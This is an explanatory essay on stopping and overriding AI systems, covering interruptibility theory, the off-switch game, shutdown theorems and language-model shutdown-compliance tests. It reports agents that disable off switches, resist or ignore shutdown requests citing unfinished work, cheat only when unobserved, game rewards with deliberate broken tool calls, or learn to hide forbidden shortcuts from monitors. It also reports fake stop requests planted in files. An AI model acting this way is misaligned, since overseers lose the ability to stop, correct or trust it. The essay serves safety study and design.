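Blame also affects what people decide. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. An earlier abstract of the paper suggests that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover", because they could point to the tool if a released defendant committed a violent crime. A judge who overrides the tool lacks that cover. Anyone who expects to be blamed only for overrides has a reason to follow the machine even when they think it is wrong.

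### Making overrides better

The clearest contrast in the evidence is between people who could check the machine's output against another source and people who could not. A reviewer should therefore have the original records and enough time to use them. The caretaker, for example, should see the sensor reading and the stock list as well as the agent's reason for ordering a pump. Her workload should also be limited so that she has time to check each request. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and she has 20 minutes, the agent should send her at most 40 requests.

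Organisations should record people's reasons for overriding, and sometimes for not overriding. The Civil Aviation Authority wants pilots to continue an unstable approach only if a specific hazard makes going around riskier, not because of schedule pressure or unease about the manoeuvre. None of these studies tested whether writing down a reason improves decisions. But the bail judges differed mainly in the information they relied on, so recording their reasons would at least let a court compare those reasons with what happened later. Organisations should record approvals as well as overrides, and should not penalise honest mistakes in either, so that people don't learn to keep quiet.

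Practice helps people carry out an override, but perhaps helps less with deciding to make one. Pilots who landed from unstable approaches were already confident about going around, so more simulator time may mainly make the manoeuvre safer. To help with the decision, the regulator recommends that the monitoring pilot make standard calls, each with an expected response. In an example from AIN, one pilot says "500 feet, unstable" and the other answers "go-around". Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the most effective single measure, because they rely less on the pilot's own sense of danger. The office equivalent is a rule agreed in advance, such as rejecting any order based on a sensor that disagrees with its neighbour.

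Finally, a company should measure how well its people override, though this is hard to do. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and could not reliably tell how good each judge was. The property company will never have that much data on one caretaker. It could instead add ten orders it knows are bad to a month's requests, block them from reaching any supplier, and count how many the caretaker rejects. It should also count the good orders she rejects, because a caretaker who rejected every order would catch all ten bad ones.

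## Whether interruptions change what a system learns

When the caretaker rejects an order, she normally affects only that order. But if the provider retrains the agent on records of its past work, the agent may learn habits from her rejections. She would welcome some of these, such as ordering fewer pumps, but not others, such as placing orders while she is away.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect what a system learns through *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its choices to collect more of them. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns a larger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing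 for the trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside. Other systems might learn to disable the stop button. They might also learn to seek interruptions, for instance if the person who carried the robot inside also handed it a box to deliver.

### A forced action in place of the agent's choice

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption using three components. A condition, I, determines from events so far whether to interrupt, for example because an operator has sent a signal. A probability, θ, sets how often the interruption then takes effect. A forced policy, such as "go back inside", chooses the agent's actions during the interruption. At each step, the agent follows the forced policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise.

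If a person carries the robot indoors, the interruption appears to be part of how the world works, which a good learner should take into account. Under the scheme, the robot performs the action "go back" itself, so the world stays the same and only the robot's choice on that occasion changes.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best if it were never interrupted again. More exactly, from any point the interrupted agent reaches, its own policy must eventually earn as much reward as the best possible policy would without interruptions. This must hold for any interruption condition and any forced policy, with θ rising towards 1.

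θ cannot always start at 1, because a robot that people sent back on every trip would never find out what continuing pays. The agent also has to keep trying actions at random. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of a random action and the chance that a stop fails can both equal one divided by the square root of the number of visits to a state. On the hundredth visit each is 10 per cent, and on the ten-thousandth 1 per cent. They fall slowly enough for the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

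A stop that fails one time in ten is hard to defend when someone is standing in the robot's path. The schedule allows such failures because it is designed for the worst case, in which people try to interrupt the robot on every trip. If they leave it alone on half its trips, it can learn from those, and every stop can take effect.

### The same robot under two learning rules

In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or step into a corridor for 0. From the corridor, continuing outside gives a reward of 1 and going back gives 0, and either action ends the trip. People make it go back half the time.

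Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they mix the old estimate with the new evidence:

- Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]
- Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the robot actually takes there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and is 1 in this example.

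Suppose the estimate for stepping into the corridor is 0.8, α is 0.1, and the robot has already learned that, once in the corridor, going back is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1. It steps out, and people send it back. Sarsa uses the value of going back, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. Q-learning uses the value of continuing because that is the best available action, so its estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.5, below the 0.6 for staying in, so the robot stays in. Q-learning's estimate approaches 1, and the robot keeps going out.

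Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which draws the next action, a′, from the robot's own policy instead of using the action forced by the interruption.

Ordinary Sarsa correctly estimates what the robot will earn from each choice. While people interrupt half the trips, sorting earns 0.6 and going out earns 0.5 on average, so the Q-learning robot earns a sixth less by going out than it could by sorting. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes more generally that an agent usually does worse if it ignores how people may override its decisions. The owner accepts the loss because the robot keeps attempting the job she wants done.

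### What the log records

Q-learning has this advantage only if the log contains the forced action. Suppose the log instead contains the action the robot had chosen, "continue", followed by a reward of 0. Continuing then appears to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so Q-learning also values going out at 0.5 and keeps the robot indoors.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to many kinds of override. Langlois and Everitt show that how a method responds to overrides depends on the objective that training pursues. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward take overrides fully into account. Researchers had suspected that the response depended on whether a method was off-policy, like Q-learning, which can learn about the best policy while following another, or on-policy, like Sarsa,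 which learns about the policy it follows. But a version of Sarsa like the repaired one is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

Researchers trained four algorithms in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor could hold the agent in place unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that score best. In another world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa made the bad choice to drink, because they ignored this interference too. A designer can get good behaviour in both worlds by logging a stop as a change to the agent's action and drunkenness as part of how the world works.

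In a third test environment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated there. Q-learning produced a policy that cheated in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, although it received less reward, because its cheating shows the supervisor the flaw in the reward.

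### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars learn to arrive quickly without getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Although nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, it learns to follow closely, because the small penalty for this reduces its reward less than the delays from Adam's braking. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

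Q-learning alone does not prevent interruptions from changing what a system learns. Suppose two warehouse robots each receive a reward of 1 when they choose the same aisle and 0 otherwise. Without interruptions, the second robot always chooses aisle A, so the first learns to choose A too. People then begin forcing the second robot into aisle B in 60 per cent of rounds. If the first robot observes only its own actions and rewards, it now estimates an average reward of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it switches to B.

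If the first robot also observes its colleague's actions, it can keep a separate estimate for each pair of actions. Matching pairs give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, however often people interrupt. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners are safe if they explore enough and their update rule does not depend on interruptions. But the number of estimates grows quickly as robots are added. Ten robots with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations of actions in every state.

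A less demanding remedy is to tell every robot when people have interrupted any of them, and to drop those steps from training. In the remaining 40 per cent of rounds, A again gives a reward of 1. The guarantee is weaker than the one for a single learner, because it covers only what the robots learn from each step, not whether they reach the best policy. Interruptions can still push the group towards one of several stable arrangements.

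Dropping interrupted steps works only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turns out. If people marked a step as interrupted whenever the robot slipped on ice, deleting those steps would leave a record in which the robot never slips.

### Retraining on records that contain overrides

Records from real use rarely meet that condition. Suppose the heating scheduler chose 17 degrees for the conference room on 100 winter days. The caretaker raised it to 21 on the 80 coldest days, and nobody complained. She left it alone on the other 20, and tenants complained on five of those.

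| How the log treats the 80 overrides | Complaint rate at 17 degrees | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the scheduler's choice, 17 | 5% | Credits 17 degrees with the comfort that 21 provided |
| Drops those days | 25% | Leaves only the mildest days |
| Records the actual setting, 21 | 25% | Accurate, but has no evidence on 17 degrees in the cold |

The scheduler would occasionally have to try 17 degrees on a very cold day, as the theory requires, to fill the gap in the last row, but the tenants would object.

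Some companies already retrain deployed systems on people's responses. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its maker, Cursor, trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor also turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

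Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never counted against it. If a success scores 1 and a failure −1, an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of failure scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded one in effect scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

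In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Neither case involved a forced action, so they do not test Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. But they show that a deployed model can learn to avoid situations where people might penalize it, and that deleting data can cause this.

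Cursor wants its models to learn from rejections, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so an agent has nothing to learn from being interrupted. The scheduler should learn from the caretaker's override when she raises the temperature because 17 degrees is too cold, but not when she turns off the heating for a plumber. If the log contains only the new setting, the scheduler can't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to record why people override it.

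Avoiding interventions may be a poor goal even when every intervention is justified. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid these stops kept the lander away from the ground. The method worked well when the supervisor intervened at almost any departure from good flying, because only good flying avoided a stop. When the stops gave less information, the lander succeeded if training also kept it close to an earlier policy that already reflected part of the task. The study used no human supervisors, whose interventions would also include mistakes.

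### Language models trained by reinforcement

The theory fits language models poorly. The Q-learning proof requires a finite set of states and every action to be tried infinitely often in every state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and most long texts occur only once. A neural network also generalises, so a correction in one situation can change its behaviour in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks as an open problem and warned that the networks might overfit to the situations that interruptions push them into.

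The training method often differs as well. Many developers adjust the model directly, without estimating a value for each action, so that outputs from high-scoring runs become more likely. This is a form of *policy search*, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made interruptible.

Suppose an agent in training earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 if a monitor ends the run. The permitted route succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A forbidden shortcut always succeeds unless the monitor steps in, which it does in 90 per cent of runs if the agent mentions the shortcut in its notes and 10 per cent if it does not. The average reward is then 0.7 for the permitted route, 0.1 for the shortcut with a note and 0.9 for the shortcut without one, so training favours hiding the shortcut. The numbers are invented, but Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which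 a learner came to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

Leaving the interrupted steps out of training does not fully solve this. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) use a common policy-search method to train simulated drones while a safety system or pilot sometimes takes over the steering. Training gives the drone's policy no credit or blame for turns it did not choose, but it still credits the policy's choices before the override according to what followed, including the override. In the warehouse, stepping into the corridor would still score only 0.5 on average, so the robot would stay in.

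### Handing control back

Conrad and colleagues focused on what happens when an override ends. Their drones keep a memory of recent traffic, which fills during an override with the results of manoeuvres that the drone's policy did not choose. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one, the collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent, although the drone's position was the same. Longer overrides caused more failures. A single override of 20 steps turned a success into a failure in 48 per cent of paired flights, compared with about 30 per cent for four overrides of five steps each.

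Erasing the policy's memory at handback made collisions more frequent because it also erased useful information. Giving the policy a signal for when someone else had been steering, and designing its memory around that signal, worked better. The best such design reduced collisions after handback by 74 per cent. The tests used simplified two-dimensional flights, but they show that an override can impair a system's later decisions even if the system learns nothing from it.

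### Knowing about a stop before it happens

Safe interruptibility concerns how a system learns, and it does not ensure that a capable planner will accept being stopped. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats it as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building advanced agents that let their makers correct them. A system that understands its surroundings could learn about its off switch from a manual before anyone used the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues that such a system will resist shutdown by default if it sees that being off would keep it from its goals.

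Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, can be safely interruptible, at least on average over time. This agent can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. But it chooses its plans as if no further interruptions would come, and the proof does not cover a planner that predicts them. Where nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, Perez would therefore rely on outside controls that work without its cooperation, such as limits on its permissions.

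## Whether a system will let itself be switched off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If this reasoning applies to deployed agents, a shutdown mechanism that needs the agent's cooperation may fail when people need it most.

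### From a goal to a reason to keep running

Suppose the heating agent's only goal is a low gas bill this winter. It can work out that the caretaker may switch it off, and that the old thermostat would then burn more gas. The argument that it will resist has four premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. It expects to achieve more of that goal if it keeps running.
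3. It can foresee a stop and make one less likely.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain.

Deployed models may not choose actions by comparing a future in which they run with one in which they don't. A language model trained to follow instructions may treat "stop" as one more instruction. But developers also train agents to finish long tasks, which rewards planning around obstacles, and these can include being stopped.

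Staying on would help a system achieve many goals if each were its only goal, but a system may have several. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that one of them may be respect for people's wishes, so anyone arguing that it will resist shutdown must explain how it weighs its goals against each other. He adds that a catastrophe would set back most goals, which gives a system about to cause one its own reason to stop. This reason applies less to ordinary faults, because an agent that orders a few unneeded pumps may not set back any of its goals.

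Whether the agent can make a stop less likely depends on what it can reach, and the deployer has some control over that.

Several theorems seem to show that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most of the goals it could have, and a shutdown removes those options. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad objects that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in 2023 by assuming that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. Thorstad answers that learning carries over to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes.

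*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent in pursuing any goal the agent treats as settled. The paper accepts an exception for an agent that is unsure of its goal and regards people as the source of information about it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this exception. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which.

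| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a judge who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

A robot that acts without asking has an expected payoff of 2. If it defers to a judge who never makes mistakes, its expected payoff is 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she is wrong with probability e, deferring is better than acting only when e is below 0.4. A judge who decides by tossing a coin has an e of 0.5, and deferring to her has an expected payoff of 1.

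More generally, let p be the chance that the action is good, g its benefit if it is good, and b its harm if it is bad. Deferring beats acting when

(1 − e) × (1 − p) × b > e × p × g

The left side is the harm the judge prevents, and the right side is the benefit she loses by stopping good actions. When g and b are equal, the condition reduces to e < 1 − p. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good should therefore defer only to someone who errs in fewer than one in a hundred decisions.

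Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a broader result, in which the action's value U can be any number. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of deferring is the average of π(U) × U, minus the larger of zero and the average of U. If the human is rational, this advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error.

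The result holds only if the human's decision whether to switch the robot off carries information about whether the robot's action is good. Lightning can also switch a robot off, but it is equally likely to strike whether the action is good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

### Why the robot might not defer

The caretaker whose review of 1,000 orders added more mistakes than it removed would fail this test if both kinds of mistake were equally bad for the company. An agent that knew her record and cared only about the company's interest would stop asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

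The agent estimates both its own accuracy and the human's, so an agent that is wrongly sure of itself has the least reason to defer, even though it is the one people most need to stop. A designer can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything, because doubt beyond what the evidence justifies makes the agent less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if the human makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty about her wishes never does best by deferring. It also criticises a common way of training language models, in which people have to choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't rank the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The inconsistency makes her look less reliable than she is,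 which weakens the robot's reason to defer to her.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make a robot ignore an order to shut down. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus. When the risky action is worth −50, that robot calculates its value as +54. It takes the action and ignores the shutdown order, because it calculates that shutting down could only make things worse. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average reward across all cases by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add to it.

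If the makers instead hard-code the robots to obey a shutdown order, the average result rises to 0.9. The human always asks for the safe action, nine robots in ten comply, and she switches off the tenth. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the point where she could stop it. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on something like one small, verified module, so that they can still be stopped when their beliefs about value are wrong.

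Even a human who reasons perfectly can lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can give an agent new reasons not to defer. Suppose the heating agent has read a notice that the gas supplier will close on Monday. The caretaker, who hasn't seen it, rejects the agent's huge gas order. Her decision is sensible given what she knows, but the agent knows it is wrong, so even an agent that shares her aims has a reason not to ask. Showing her the notice would help only if she had time to read it and grounds to trust it.

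In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions whether the robot would choose to learn from the human. The off-switch theorem relies on the standard decision-theory principle that free information never makes a decision worse on average. An agent that handles risk or uncertainty by other rules may turn down such information. Even an agent that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. Benavoli and colleagues answer such objections by including human error in their model, but they leave open how an agent should keep revising its beliefs over time.

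### Compensating the agent for a stop

*Utility indifference* is an older approach, which Nate Soares and colleagues examined in *Corrigibility* (2015). The designers keep the agent's goal but adjust its reward so that it expects as much from being shut down as from continuing to run. If it expects 100 from continuing, a shutdown also yields 100. The agent then gains nothing by preventing a shutdown or causing one.

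Carey shows that the balance is fragile. If the agent could dismantle the switch and use the freed memory for work worth 0.1, it would do so, because dismantling the switch would yield 100.1 and leaving it alone would yield 100. If dismantling instead reduced the total by 0.1, the agent would leave the switch alone, but designers can't count on that. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to make sure that other programs it starts can be stopped.

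A much larger reward for shutting down would make even an agent that is working properly switch itself off. Designers could keep the agent exactly indifferent and let the human break ties, but then the human would have to make every decision in which shutdown is an option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this approach can at best make an agent indifferent, whereas their uncertain robot has a reason to keep its switch working.

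### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that agents with ordinary preferences have difficulty meeting all three conditions at once.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press an agent's off button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. It values running at 10 and being off at 4. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7 on average, lowering the chance is worth 9.4, and raising it is worth 4.6, so the agent lowers it. If the agent valued being off more than running, it would raise the chance instead. It leaves the button alone only if it values the two equally.

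Thornley's first theorem is that an agent will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference. His second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The first theorem assumes mostly familiar rules of consistent choice, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes, more controversially, that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

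Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes can prefer to keep running and still stop when asked. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm. It also makes continuing an act of disobedience, which matters to such an agent.

The reply shows that the theorems alone don't make resistance likely. But it assumes that the agent cares enough about people's wishes, and Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce agents that always do what people want. The reply also mainly concerns what an agent does after it receives a shutdown request, and an agent that obeys such requests may still learn to avoid receiving them.

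### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes dropping the rule that an agent must either rank two outcomes or regard them as equally good. His agent ranks two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It prefers finishing ten jobs in five days to finishing eight in five days, but it has no preference between running for five days and running for two.

An agent that can't rank two outcomes differs from an indifferent one in how it responds to a small bonus. The indifferent agent takes the option with the extra 0.1, as in the case of the freed memory. An agent that can't rank the outcomes may still be unable to do so after one improves slightly, just as someone torn between two careers stays torn when one salary rises by a dollar. A small gain from dismantling the switch therefore need not lead such an agent to dismantle it.

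Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to make the game longer. The training made repeating the same game length less rewarding, so the agents learned to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as they could within each length. They came close to the best possible scores for both varying the length and collecting coins.

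Thorstad objects that choosing short and long games equally often wastes opportunities. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent takes the 100, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

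The loss arises only if the agent itself influences how long it runs. The property company can renew the heating agent's server contract, so the agent doesn't need to care whether the contract is renewed. An agent deployed to keep a website online is a harder case, because staying in operation is part of its job.

### Absolute priority for the stop command

Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience to the stop command above every task. A long enough list of tasks can outweigh any fixed bonus for obeying. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, an agent with eleven tasks left gains 110 by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks negligible, so the agent couldn't tell a useful task from a useless one.

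One proposal gives each of the system's options two scores. The first records whether the system is on or off as the human commanded, and the second records how well it does its tasks. The second score counts only when options tie on the first. Designers would set the first score by hand and have the system learn only the second from people's choices. If it had to learn both from data that didn't record the command, it might infer that people always want it on, or always want it off.

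Absolute priorities can stop a system from acting when outcomes are uncertain. Every car journey carries a small risk of killing someone, so a car that put "do not kill" above all else might never leave the garage. Benavoli and colleagues think that a stop command avoids most of this problem, because its meaning is clear and a pilot or a fallback system can take over. Some of the problem remains if the agent might miss a command, because a heating agent that put obedience first could spend all its time checking its connection to the caretaker and none on the heating.

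The proposal also treats the human's command as fixed. An agent gets the full first score for obeying either "stop" or "carry on", so the number of tasks completed breaks the tie. More tasks get done if the human says "carry on", so the ranking still leaves the agent a reason to influence what she says. How to build such a ranking into a real system is also an open question.

### Systems that aim at their own shutdown

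*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving a system shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. The system works inside two nested sandboxes, which limit what software can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and a shutdown button lies between them.

The designers should build the inner sandbox so that any ability that would worry them also lets the system escape it. For instance, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down when it visits. A system that gained unrestricted web access would then visit that page. A weaker system can't escape, so it does its work instead.

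Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system this way, and it needs four strong assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is already enough to open the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with abilities between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system does press the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

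The last assumption may be the weakest because, as Conitzer acknowledges, a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox. He also worries that a system might waste effort looking for a way to shut down, and that people might depend on it for years before it finds one.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had proposed a similar system. They discuss the objection that it would manipulate people into switching it off, but consider the problem less serious than it looks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a system comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake and may stay on to keep taking them.

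The safety valve guards against unexpected ability, not ordinary error. The heating agent with a broken sensor isn't becoming more capable, so the valve wouldn't stop it from ordering more pumps.

### What language models do when told to stop

In constructed tests, some language models interfered with their own shutdown while they still had a task to finish. Researchers disagree about whether unclear instructions explain this. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models and found that clearer instructions greatly reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model. Most of the remaining interference came from a single model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, eliminated the interference in three models with even clearer instructions. They think the models had two conflicting orders and prioritized the wrong one.

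The counterargument is that a model may comply when told to and still reason that being shut down would interfere with its task. Developers can forbid one harmful result of such reasoning but can't list all the others in advance. Neither explanation requires a wish to survive. The difference between them matters less to operators than to researchers, because people also give unclear instructions in everyday use.

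Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured in *ShutdownMod* how often models comply with a plain request to stop. They took records of agents doing software work, inserted a request at various points and classified 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases across three sets of tasks. Some confirmed the signature but carried on, citing unfinished work.

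In smaller tests, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted fake stop requests, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and query results it read while working. The table shows results for five of the models on Terminal-Bench 2, the task set with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped at a fake request |
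|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent a shutdown request, the models tended either to obey fake requests or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request, but anyone who could place a sentence in its files could usually stop it too. Qwen obeyed no fake requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests in this set without a signature check and none with one.

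The tests covered only software work and six wordings of the request to stop. They also gave the models no chance to prevent that request, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever making it would count as fully compliant.

### Keeping the stop outside the model

In these tests, a model's reply of "terminate" did not stop anything, because a model's output takes effect only through the agent program. That program can also check the signature and halt the agent without the model's input. The stop then does not depend on the model's willingness to leave its work unfinished, and a fake request in a file cannot trigger it because the program accepts commands only through its own channel.

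Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on preventing systems from resisting a stop but have no robust solution yet. A deployer therefore shouldn't make a stop depend on any of the preferences described above. Carey's small, verified module is easier to build as part of the agent program than inside a neural network, which nobody can inspect line by line.

The model's cooperation is still useful for an orderly stop. The property company could give its agent 60 seconds to finish or reverse a bank transfer and list any open orders. The program would then halt the agent regardless of its reply. As with any outside control, the agent must not be able to change the timer.

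Shutdown controls don't help if nobody uses them. An agent can prevent a shutdown without touching the switch by convincing a caretaker that a sensor is fine, so she must see the sensor's readings on a display that the agent can't alter.

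## Who should be able to stop a system

The caretaker can see that the sensor is broken, but the company has given the authority to stop the orders to the department that owns the purchasing account. Its staff have gone home. The company could instead give that authority to the caretaker, to everyone in the building, or to the agent's provider. Each choice changes how quickly someone can stop the orders and who can misuse that authority.

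### Six possible holders

| Who could stop it | Speed | Knowledge | Incentive | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | Seconds, if a stop is within reach | Sees the harm, but not what a stop would disturb | Loses little by stopping, but may leave it to others | Large: pranks and sabotage, often untraceable |
| User | Seconds to minutes | Knows what she asked for | Wants the task finished | Small, if she can stop only her own tasks |
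| Trained operator | Seconds to minutes, while on duty | Knows how to stop safely | May fear blame for a needless stop | Moderate; a log can show who acted |
| Deployer | Minutes to days | Knows what depends on the system | Earns from the system and pays for the stop | Moderate: may keep a harmful system running |
| Provider | Minutes to hours | Knows the model, but not each customer's situation | Protects its reputation, but also its revenue | Large: can cut off every customer |
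| Infrastructure company | Minutes, once it knows what to stop | Sees machines and traffic, seldom their purpose | Little reason to act unless someone orders it to | Large: can cut off unrelated customers |

The people who can stop a system fastest tend to know least about what stopping it will disrupt, and those who know more often have a financial reason to keep it running. Perez points out that banks, hospitals and airlines notice AI failures before the provider does. An airline has engineers who can challenge an aircraft maker, but a company that deploys an AI model usually can't inspect the model and has to rely on what the provider says about it.

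Sharing authority among several companies creates a different problem, because someone has to get them to act together. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, required antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers to cooperate. They did so voluntarily, and one participant, whom Perez quotes, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

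### A button that anyone can press

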